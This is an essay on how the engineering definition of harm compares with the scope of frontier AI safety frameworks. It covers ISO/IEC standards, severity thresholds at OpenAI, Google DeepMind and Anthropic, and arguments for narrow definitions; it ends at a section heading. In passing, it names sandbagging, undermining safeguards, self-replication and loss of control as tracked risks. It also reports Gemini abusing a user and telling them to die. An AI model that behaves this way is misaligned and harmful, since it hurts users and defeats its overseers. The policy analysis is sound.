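# How the engineering definition of harm shapes frontier AI safety frameworks

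## What safety engineers mean by harm, hazard and malfunction

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that keeps machines from injuring people when their control systems fail. Its devices include cut-outs that stop boilers from bursting and interlocks that keep two trains off the same stretch of track. Since 1990, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have jointly maintained the field's shared vocabulary, which defines harm as injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. A biased hiring decision or a corrupted election does not count as harm under this definition unless it leads to such injury or damage.

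Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks each company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of ability. These frameworks deal mostly with deliberate misuse, such as someone asking a model for help with a weapon. Deliberate misuse falls outside functional safety and is handled by a different profession, so the common claim that the frameworks inherited engineers' narrow idea of harm is only partly right.

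### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51, defines harm and hazard for people who write other standards. For example, a tank of compressed gas in a chemical plant contains a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. A worker who walks past the tank is in a hazardous situation, because the worker is exposed to the hazard. If the pressure rises beyond what the tank can hold, that is a hazardous event, meaning one that can cause harm. Any resulting burns to the worker or damage to the building are harm. The guide's definition of harm covers injuries to people and damage to their health, as well as damage to property or the environment.

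Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability into three parts: people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A plant manager can therefore lower the risk without changing the tank, by moving the footpath or fitting an alarm that gives workers a minute to leave. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after protective measures are in place, so nothing is absolutely safe. For this reason, ISO/IEC recommend the term "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

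The guide's second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), used the term "harmful event" where the third edition uses "hazardous event". A harmful event was one that resulted in harm. The newer term also covers events such as a tank bursting in an empty yard, which suits engineers because they want to count near misses before anyone dies.

The main standard for functional safety is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), or IEC 61508. It builds on Guide 51 and shares most of its terms. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces the definitions with their notes. According to one note, hazards include fast-acting dangers such as fire and explosion, and also toxic releases with a long-term effect on a person's health. The definition restricts the kind of damage but not how long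 it takes, which matters for any argument about slow harm.

Engineers can define harm more broadly than the international standards do. *Definitions and Terminology*, a textbook chapter on safety engineering, includes deaths, injuries, property loss, pollution and any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider deleterious. Under that definition, a legislature could make discrimination an engineering harm by regulating it. The chapter follows a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in treating risk as the expected value of harm, but it also allows different harms to be listed without being added together, such as dollars, human deaths, species lost and tonnes of greenhouse gas.

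### What happened to the word "physical"

ISO and IEC have changed their definition of harm twice. The first edition of their *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) defined harm as "physical injury and/or damage to health or property", without mentioning the environment. In 1999 they added the environment but kept the word "physical", in the phrase "physical injury or damage to the health of people". They removed "physical" in 2014. The foreword to the 2014 edition lists eight main changes, including the move from harmful to hazardous events and new provisions for vulnerable consumers. It does not list the removal of "physical", unless a vague entry about updated terms for consumer safety covers it.

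It is unclear from the wording whether deleting "physical" brought psychological harm into the definition. In the 1999 text, "physical" may modify only "injury", in which case the definition already covered damage to health, including mental health, and the deletion only tidied the wording. If "physical" instead modifies the whole phrase about people, the deletion allowed the definition to include psychological harm. The guide defines neither "injury" nor "health".

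A companion guide on child safety from the same year covers only bodily harm (ISO/IEC, 2014). It expressly excludes psychological harm, such as intimidation, and intentional harm, such as child abuse. One could argue that if the drafters had wanted to exclude psychological harm from the other guide, they would have said so there too. One could also argue that the exclusion shows what standards writers normally mean by harm. The first argument seems slightly better as a reading of the text, and the second as a guess about practice.

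Functional safety has not yet adopted the change. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 cites the 1999 guide by date, so it still relies on the older text, and the definition of harm that Fowler quotes from it still includes "physical". So does the entry for *harm* (2013) in Electropedia, IEC's online dictionary. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), cites the 2014 guide instead. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the final version should appear in early 2027.

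Under any of these wordings, psychological injury is about the limit of what counts as harm. Weakened courts, unfair loan decisions and public distrust of what people read do not count in themselves, because they damage something other than people's health, property or the environment. They sometimes lead to damage that does count.

### Outcomes and causes

The definition of harm limits which outcomes count. People often confuse this with a separate limit on which causes count, which comes from the scope of functional safety. In the IEC definition that Fowler quotes, functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems functioning correctly. Those systems are added to a machine or process that is dangerous without them, which IEC calls the equipment under control. The gas tank, for example, is dangerous with or without a pressure cut-out. Functional safety covers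 what the cut-out must do and how rarely it may fail to do it.

Electric shock shows that the two limits are separate. A technician who touches a live controller and dies has suffered harm under every edition of Guide 51. Yet IEC's 2025 draft excludes hazards that arise from the electronic equipment itself, such as electric shock, presumably because they have nothing to do with whether the protective function works. Conversely, a hotel booking system that crashes and loses a week's reservations has malfunctioned but caused no injury or physical damage. IEC does, however, let engineers use the standard to specify systems that protect equipment or product where a failure could have serious economic consequences.

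ISO 26262, which adapts functional safety to road vehicles, explicitly covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from those hazards. A brake controller that fails to respond to the pedal has malfunctioned, but it is less clear whether one has malfunctioned if it does exactly what its designers specified on a kind of road they never imagined.

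*Definitions and Terminology* defines a failure as a system not performing its "required or expected function", and a fault as the anomaly behind the failure. On this account, an error can enter at any stage, starting with a requirements specification that does not match the world in which the system will work. Testing the system against that specification will not find the error.

An engineer who looks only at malfunctions can miss most of the danger. Fowler criticizes some safety methods in rail and air traffic control for concentrating on how reliably protective systems worked and neglecting how much risk they removed when they did work. He raises a similar objection about self-driving cars, which Britain's transport secretary promoted in 2021 by saying that 85% of road accidents involve some human error. Fowler objects that this figure leaves out the countless accidents that human drivers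 prevent. Deaths could rise if a machine that never broke down but saw less well than a human replaced the driver.

### Harm without failure, and harm on purpose

Driver-assistance systems made harm without malfunction a practical problem. A camera can miss a pedestrian in low sun while every component works as specified, and a standard about malfunctions does little to address that risk. ISO 21448 addresses it under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on the trouble caused by Chinese having one word for both safety and security, describes SOTIF as covering unreasonable risk that arises without any system fault, from an inadequate function, performance limits, or foreseeable misuse. The new standard widened the list of causes, but harm still meant people getting hurt.

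In ISO/IEC Guide 51, where the term has appeared since 1999, foreseeable misuse means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. This includes the behaviour of all types of users, and the guide mentions children, the elderly and people with disabilities. One example is a driver who takes both hands off the wheel because the car seems to be steering well by itself. The term does not cover deliberate abuse, such as aiming a car at a crowd.

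Separate standards cover malicious attacks. Zhao describes ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity for vehicle makers, and the IEC 62443 series, for the owners, integrators and suppliers of industrial control systems. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 does require engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but it leaves precautions against intruders to the security standards. For machinery, IEC likewise refers readers to a separate technical report for security measures.

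Engineers separate safety from security because an attacker acts on purpose. Worn parts, operator slips and bad weather can defeat a safety system only by accident, whereas an attacker learns and will strike on the one day of the year when the protection is off. Zhao borrows a shorthand from Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on assurance for critical systems: safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security the harm its surroundings may do to the system. A security breach can also cause a safety accident, as when an attack disables a train's brakes.

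The shorthand fits misuse badly, and misuse is the case that matters most in frontier AI frameworks. A person who uses a working system to hurt a third party has not attacked the system, and the system has not malfunctioned. This is a safety problem because of the direction of the harm, but the intent behind it also makes it a security problem. The British government chose the security label in February 2025, when, as Zhao recounts, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its work.

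### From a tolerable rate to an integrity level

The narrow definition lets engineers do arithmetic. Suppose that the pressure in the gas tank would exceed its limit 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and that without protection the tank would burst each time. Suppose also that the people responsible have settled on a tolerable rate of 0.0002 bursts a year, or one in 5,000 years. The protection must then reduce the rate by a factor of

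0.1 ÷ 0.0002 = 500.

Each overpressure is a demand on the cut-out. If the cut-out fails on a fraction *p* of demands, the tank bursts 0.1 × *p* times a year, so *p* can be at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002, or two failures per thousand demands.

IEC sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The failure bands below come from Fowler and apply to a function that acts only occasionally and on demand. The risk reduction is the inverse of the failure band.

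| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A target of 0.002 falls in level 2, but a cut-out can meet level 2 and still miss the target. One that failed on 0.009 of demands would be in level 2 yet allow 0.0009 bursts a year, four and a half times the tolerable rate. Functions that work continuously have a parallel scale, measured in dangerous failures per hour.

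Fowler adds that the 0.002 has to cover every way the protection can fail. The cut-out may not work at all, may work too slowly for a sudden surge, or may trip at the wrong moment and create a new danger. If one overpressure in a thousand rises too fast for a cut-out of this design, those cases use up half the allowance before any component wears out.

The division itself is trivial, and the difficulty lies in what has to be in place before anyone can do it:

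- **A specified function.** The cut-out must close a given valve at a given pressure within a given time, so that anyone can tell whether it did.
- **A known context.** Fowler stresses that whether a system is safe depends on its physical, operating, legal and maintenance environment. The same cut-out on a tank beside a school needs a new calculation.
- **Countable events.** Overpressures must resemble one another enough to count, and engineers must have some basis for the figure of 0.1. Fowler grants that estimating the unprotected risk can be quite difficult.
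- **An agreed tolerable rate.** In the 1999 guide ISO/IEC describe this as a balance between the ideal of absolute safety and such things as benefit to the user, cost and social convention. Severity enters the sum here, since a burst that could kill fifty people calls for a lower rate than one that could kill a single worker.

The third condition is hard to meet for software, even in ordinary engineering. A laboratory can measure how fast a valve wears out, but a programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever certain inputs trigger it. The IEC acknowledges that the probability of such systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", so it lets engineers claim the target for a function if they have met all the requirements in the standard. For a program, level 2 is therefore largely a record of how carefully people built and checked it, used in place of a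 measured failure rate.

### Why the narrow definition worked

Nuclear power, aviation and the process industries could largely meet these conditions, and IEC 61508 has its roots in process plants. Accidents in these industries are easy to notice, and investigators can usually trace a burst vessel or a crashed aircraft to particular physical causes. Deaths and injuries also mean the same thing across years and countries. *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 a year, and cites an older study of a group of airlines that put the risk of a commercial flight at about 1 in 4.5 million. People with very different politics can agree that neither figure should get worse, and a designer can work towards a target of that kind.

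In these industries, other institutions also dealt with the losses that the definition left out. A power station may lower house prices or divide a town, for example. Planning inquiries, courts and parliaments handled such problems, usually before construction began, and nobody expected the designer of a reactor's shutdown system to solve them.

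## The developers' view: a framework should cover only the most severe harms

Like engineers, frontier AI developers divide the work of managing harms, but by severity rather than kind. They reserve their safety frameworks for the worst outcomes and leave the rest to usage rules, monitoring and research. OpenAI explains in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

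OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A burst gas tank that killed one worker would fall far short of this threshold, although a safety engineer would treat it as a textbook case of harm. OpenAI's definition is broader than the engineering one in one respect. Guide 51 covers damage to property, but economic damage can occur without any property damage, for example if a cyberattack stopped card payments across a continent for a month.

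This definition applies regardless of what causes the harm. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against a malicious user who gets a model to help with an attack and a misaligned model that does the damage by itself, but it uses the same severity threshold for both. OpenAI starts with an outcome severe enough to meet that threshold and looks for ways AI could cause it, whereas an engineer working to IEC 61508 asks how a protective function might fail.

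OpenAI does not explain why severe risks would otherwise get too little attention, but a hypothetical example illustrates the likely reasoning. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but the epidemic will almost certainly not happen, and a company that set its safety budget by past incidents would spend nothing on preventing it. The company would instead spend the money on a fault that kills five people a year, because that fault leaves victims, lawsuits and news reports. OpenAI comes close to this argument when it notes that new kinds of severe risk may require significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

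The arithmetic supports a separate process for rare disasters, but it doesn't justify leaving small, frequent harms without a process of their own, because a thousand incidents that each kill one person cause as many deaths as one incident that kills a thousand.

Other developers have taken the same approach. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The first common element it lists is a set of capability thresholds at which a model would pose severe risk.

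### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI makes the capability behind such a risk a Tracked Category, meaning that the company measures the capability in its new frontier models and prepares safeguards for when the capability becomes dangerous. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a framework by Meta. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents them as a way to decide which risks to prepare for in advance.

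A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the AI capability to the severe harm. For a biological weapon, OpenAI divides the path into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and tests whether a model supplies critical information along the way. The plausibility test excludes feared harms that nobody can yet break down into steps. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not tracking a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, saying that the threat models were not mature enough.

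To count as measurable, a risk needs capability tests whose results closely track the potential for harm. Nuclear risk seems to have failed this requirement. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological capabilities in 2025, saying that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which affect how likely an attack is. Even a risk as severe as a nuclear explosion in a city can therefore drop off OpenAI's list because the company lacks the means to examine it.

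The severity test applies to a whole area of capability, so a framework can also cover less severe harms within that area. Cybersecurity qualifies because some attacks could do damage on the required scale, and OpenAI then measures a model's general ability to carry out attacks. A ransomware attack on a hospital that led to twenty deaths would not count as severe harm, but a model capable of it might still need safeguards. The test excludes areas in which even the worst credible case would not be severe enough, such as help with shoplifting.

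An outcome is net new if people could not have caused it with the tools available in about 2021, without frontier AI. The comparison covers scale, cost and the kind of person responsible. Terrorists have made nerve gas without AI, for example, but a nerve gas attack by someone with a year of undergraduate chemistry could still be net new. The test excludes misuse in which AI only replaces a search engine. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before it, many small steps could add up to a large danger without any one of them counting as new. Safety engineers have no such test and count a burst tank as harm even if many tanks have burst before.

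The remaining test is that the harm must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. An attack on a power grid would meet the first condition. OpenAI relies on the second for AI self-improvement, its term for AI that speeds up AI research, because new dangers might emerge faster than people could respond. The test excludes harm that builds slowly enough for people to notice and correct, such as a gradual loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. It is harder to apply to harm that is both slow and permanent. Nobody can undo several thousand deaths spread over ten years, but a company that acted in the first year could prevent most of them. Those deaths would probably fail the test under OpenAI's wording, because a feasible remedy existed.

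Three areas met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put five others into Research Categories, which it studies without setting capability thresholds for them. These are nuclear and radiological capabilities, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means underperforming in tests. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

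The tests leave much to judgment. OpenAI describes the consequences of self-improvement as hard to predict, which fits poorly with the requirement for a causal path. It still tracks self-improvement, but not self-replication.

### What tracking leads to

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked capability. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical when it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

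Tracking a risk can evidently delay a developer's work by weeks. In 2026 a model reached Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, reports that with the right tools and access the Astra model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already slowed development by then. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and introduced monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It attributed these measures to early evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving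 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI puts a number on how bad a disaster must be to count, but unlike the gas tank's engineers, it doesn't put one on how unlikely its safeguards must make that disaster. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, finds the structure more sensible than the previous version's. But he objects that OpenAI generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

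### Where other frameworks set the bar

OpenAI sets a lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, the new threshold is at least 40 times lower for deaths, and the threshold for money is at least 200 times lower. When it released the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

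The lower figures barely changed the level of ability at which OpenAI acts. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and its descriptions of the upper two match the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. The cyber tiers are also close to the older thresholds. This makes sense because testers can check whether a model helps a novice make a known nerve agent, but not whether the novice would then kill 60 people or 6,000.

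The list of risks has grown to include harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI has not yet set tiers, and loss of control, for which most tiers are exploratory.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as one at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set it, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths to such harm and then the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Version 3.1, from April 2026, adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". The glossary defines both kinds of level in these terms but doesn't define severe or significant harm, and the framework gives no numerical threshold for either, so readers can't tell where each begins.

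This leaves a lot to the company's discretion. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately defines catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic deals with legal definitions in separate documents to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most. The policy comes closest to a measure in a footnote on novel chemical and biological weapons, which sets the standard at consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so Anthropic's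 threshold for novel weapons is far above OpenAI's. Anthropic does not apply the comparison to its threshold for known weapons. OpenAI would count an attack that killed 3,000 people as severe harm, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would call it catastrophic.

| Framework | Bar | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
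| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from one incident | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Severe harm, and significant harm for some risks; no numbers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
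| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Catastrophic risk in its plain meaning; no number | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |

The developers revise these frameworks often. In August 2026 OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its current Preparedness Framework and would update it. By early November it had apparently not done so, since the latest entries on its news page, *Safety*, did not include a new version. Meanwhile, it had started on a framework for the safety documents it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing a frontier training run, as it explained in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

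In the original version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy still singles out the most severe harms, but the company no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do.

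All three companies also ask how much danger AI adds to what people could already do, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A developer can also do less about a severe risk on its list because of what competitors release. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, and remains more protective than that company. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models are already available with few safeguards.

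### Harms below the bar

The drawback of a high threshold is that, for harms below it, the developer has set no level of model capability at which it must act and no test result that would delay a release. If a new model gave confident but wrong advice about drug doses and a few hundred people ended up in hospital, nothing in the Preparedness Framework would have delayed its release.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a company should track and evaluate a risk long before it becomes a problem, and that this is the whole point of a preparedness framework. His example is persuasion, but his argument applies to any risk that OpenAI leaves out for the moment. A company that doesn't measure a capability until it looks severe is poorly placed to notice when it becomes severe. OpenAI's Research Categories and its periodic reviews of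 what it tracks partly address this, but the reviews will only catch a neglected risk if somebody has been collecting evidence about it.

The developers reply that other policies cover the lesser harms. OpenAI says in the same footnote that sets the bar that its wider safety work addresses many risks below it. This work includes the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and investigations into people who misuse its products. Google DeepMind refers to Google's general AI responsibility and safety practices. Anthropic names its research on societal impacts and its Usage Policy, which tells customers what they may not do with its models. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI published an updated Model Spec, a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, and a report on disrupting "false front" operations that used AI.

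The reply shows that people at these companies work on lesser harms, but not that any of those harms could stop a release. A usage policy binds customers once they have the product, and investigators look for misuse that has already begun. The Model Spec can influence a model before release, but the Preparedness Framework does not require a model to meet any minimum standard of compliance with it. A company may still choose to delay a launch over such problems, and Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it. But outsiders cannot hold a company to a standard it never announced.

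The objection overstates the gap in one respect, because safeguards against severe harms often prevent smaller harms of the same type. A filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas will block them whether the user wants to attack a stadium or a neighbour. These safeguards do not prevent errors about drug doses, because such errors do not come from any of the capabilities that the developers track. Although the developers say they select risks by size, the likelihood that a safeguard will be in place for a small harm before release depends largely on the type of harm.

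One remedy is a second, lower threshold with lighter requirements, such as Google DeepMind's tracked levels. Once a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind will not release it outside the company until an internal governance body accepts the residual risk. Staff do not have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe), as they must for a critical level. So far the company has set tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and for models that might evade human control, though it says it may add other risks.

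## The case for keeping the definition of harm narrow

AI developers set the scope of their safety frameworks by how severe an outcome is. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues at the University of York (2025) defend a limit based on the kind of harm. They argue that safety assessments of AI should cover physical and psychological harm but not systemic harm, by which they mean damage that goes beyond individuals to communities and institutions, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms.

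Fearnley and colleagues start from the reasons engineers settled on physical harm, which is easy to observe and count and is politically neutral. They add that older machines could do little other damage because they were simple and mostly worked within one industry. The same isn't true of AI, which is why Fearnley and colleagues want to expand the definition somewhat.

People who agree that injuries are bad may still disagree about which risks are acceptable. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) applies the engineers' definition of safety to AI and treats the acceptability of a risk as a social question rather than a technical one. For example, people who all think crashes are bad still disagree about whether to allow driverless cars in their city.

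A better reason for a narrow definition is that it lets an assessor complete the assessment. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to decide how urgently patients need to be seen. An assessor can list the ways it might injure someone, such as telling a man with chest pain to wait until Monday, and test for each. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, consider it fundamental to be confident that such a list is complete. Nobody could have that confidence if the list also had to include the chatbot's effects on nurses' wages and on public trust in doctors.

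A narrow definition also keeps trade-offs visible. The hospital could probably make its chatbot safer by letting it read every patient's full medical record, but patients would lose privacy. Managers can see that loss if safety and privacy are separate, but a single verdict of "safe" may hide it if privacy is part of safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, raise another risk, "safetywashing", in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. This is easier when safety can mean almost anything good.

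### Two arguments against assessing systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues' main argument is that systemic harms are hard to handle at every stage of a safety assessment. An assessor identifies what could go wrong, analyses how likely and how severe it is, and then judges whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy. For the gas tank, an engineer needed to know how often the pressure would exceed the limit. To estimate the risk that a text generator poses to democracy, an analyst would have to predict how many people will read its false stories, how many will believe them, and how parties, newspapers and voters will react over several years. Fearnley and colleagues also cite research on speech generators which found that nobody can identify such risks directly from a model's outputs.

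They call these difficulties intractable, but their evidence shows only that nobody has a reliable method yet. They also write that there is "a long way to go" in turning broad principles into practice.

Their other argument, which would hold even with a better method, is that if safety includes every value that AI might damage, the word no longer distinguishes safety problems from any others, and the discipline takes on more work than it can do. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". They also borrow an analogy from the journalist Albergotti (2024), who asks readers in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm, also had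 to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs, check that every product is safe and cut carbon emissions.

The analogy is persuasive largely because other bodies do some of those jobs. The United States has separate commissions for discrimination at work and dangerous products, so if an inspector ignores a biased promotion, the victim can still complain elsewhere. The analogy therefore supports a narrow definition of AI safety only to the extent that somebody else deals with the harms that definition leaves out.

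Albergotti's own argument is more political. He worries that if the people who work on bioweapons risks also decide which ethnicities an image generator should depict, people who object to the image decisions will turn against the bioweapons work too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, told him that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair need different names. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the term "AI safety" had always been broad.

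The history of the British government's AI Safety Institute offers some support for Albergotti's worry. The institute initially listed systemic discrimination among matters relevant to safety, but later changed its name and turned towards security. That change is consistent with a broad definition being politically fragile, although it does not show that the breadth caused it.

### Why psychological harm gets in

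Engineers already pay some attention to their users' minds, but mostly to prevent crashes. They simplify cockpit displays, for instance, because an overloaded pilot reacts more slowly. Fearnley and colleagues want safety assessors to count psychological harm for its own sake. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner. Burnout can lead to mistakes that injure patients, but on this view the clinicians' suffering would count even if no patient came to harm.

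Fearnley and colleagues cite the regulation of social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia passed a ban on social media for children under 16 in 2024. They also cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which would have banned certain manipulative systems likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They reason that if lawmakers can treat psychological harm as a matter of online safety, engineers can treat it as a matter of AI safety.

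The precedent shows that lawmakers are willing to name psychological harm, but not that an engineer can estimate how often it will occur. Fearnley and Habli concede that current laws do not define psychological harm. By the same reasoning, racial discrimination has at least as strong a claim to count as harm, because many countries outlawed it decades before they regulated social media.

Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and they set the threshold low. Frustration, sadness and anger count, as does a new or worsened mental illness. They reject a higher threshold, such as a medical diagnosis, because it would leave out much of what users experience. The British law they cite sets a higher threshold in places. For example, its offence of sending false communications applies only if the sender intended to cause "non-trivial" harm.

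A low threshold for harm does not make every chatbot unsafe, even though every chatbot annoys someone, because a system is unsafe only if it poses an unacceptable risk of harm, and risk depends on severity as well as probability. If a chatbot with 100 million users irritates one in ten of them and pushes one in a million into severe depression, it has harmed 10 million people slightly and 100 people badly. An assessor could accept the irritation and still declare the chatbot unsafe because of the 100 cases of depression. Engineers do the same with bodily harm. They count a finger pinched in a lift door as an injury, but they don't close the building over it.

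This only works if the assessor sets a separate tolerable rate for each level of severity, or gives mild harms a very small weight. If the assessor counted all cases of harm equally, the 10 million irritated users would far outweigh the 100 depressed ones.

### A bow-tie for toxic output

Fearnley and colleagues draw a bow-tie diagram to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. Safety engineers use these diagrams to map the causes and consequences of an unwanted event, which goes in the middle. In the paper's diagram, the event is toxic output from a chatbot, meaning abusive or otherwise harmful text. The paper describes a real case in which a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, and Gemini replied with a string of insults and finally told the user to die.

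The analyst next writes the possible causes on the left. Fearnley and colleagues give the example of insufficient monitoring by the developers. A strict analyst might object that this is a missing safeguard and that the cause is something like abusive text in the training data. The analyst then places preventive controls between the causes and the knot to stop the event from happening. These include more adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output, and algorithms that put users' psychological safety ahead of keeping them on the platform.

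The consequences, in this case minor and major psychological harm, go on the right. Reactive controls go between the knot and the consequences, and they limit the damage once the event has happened. Fearnley and colleagues suggest limiting how much a person can use the chatbot, especially for vulnerable groups such as children. Such a limit could prevent repeated exposure, but it would not help someone who has just read the first message. A fuller diagram would also show escalation factors, conditions that weaken the controls, such as a software update that nobody tested against the old prompts.

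The bow-tie diagram helps an assessor see where safeguards are missing. It contains no probabilities, so it helps identify risks but not estimate their likelihood. It would also work for a systemic harm. An analyst could put an unfair loan refusal at the knot, with skewed training data on the left as a cause and lasting racial inequality on the right as a consequence. Tests for bias would be a preventive control, and a right of appeal would be a reactive one. If the bow-tie is evidence that safety methods can accommodate psychological harm, it is equally good evidence that they can accommodate some systemic harms.

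The example also weakens the claim to political neutrality. Deciding which outputs are toxic is a form of content moderation, and the critics Albergotti describes see content moderation as inherently political.

### Whether psychological harm is easier to assess

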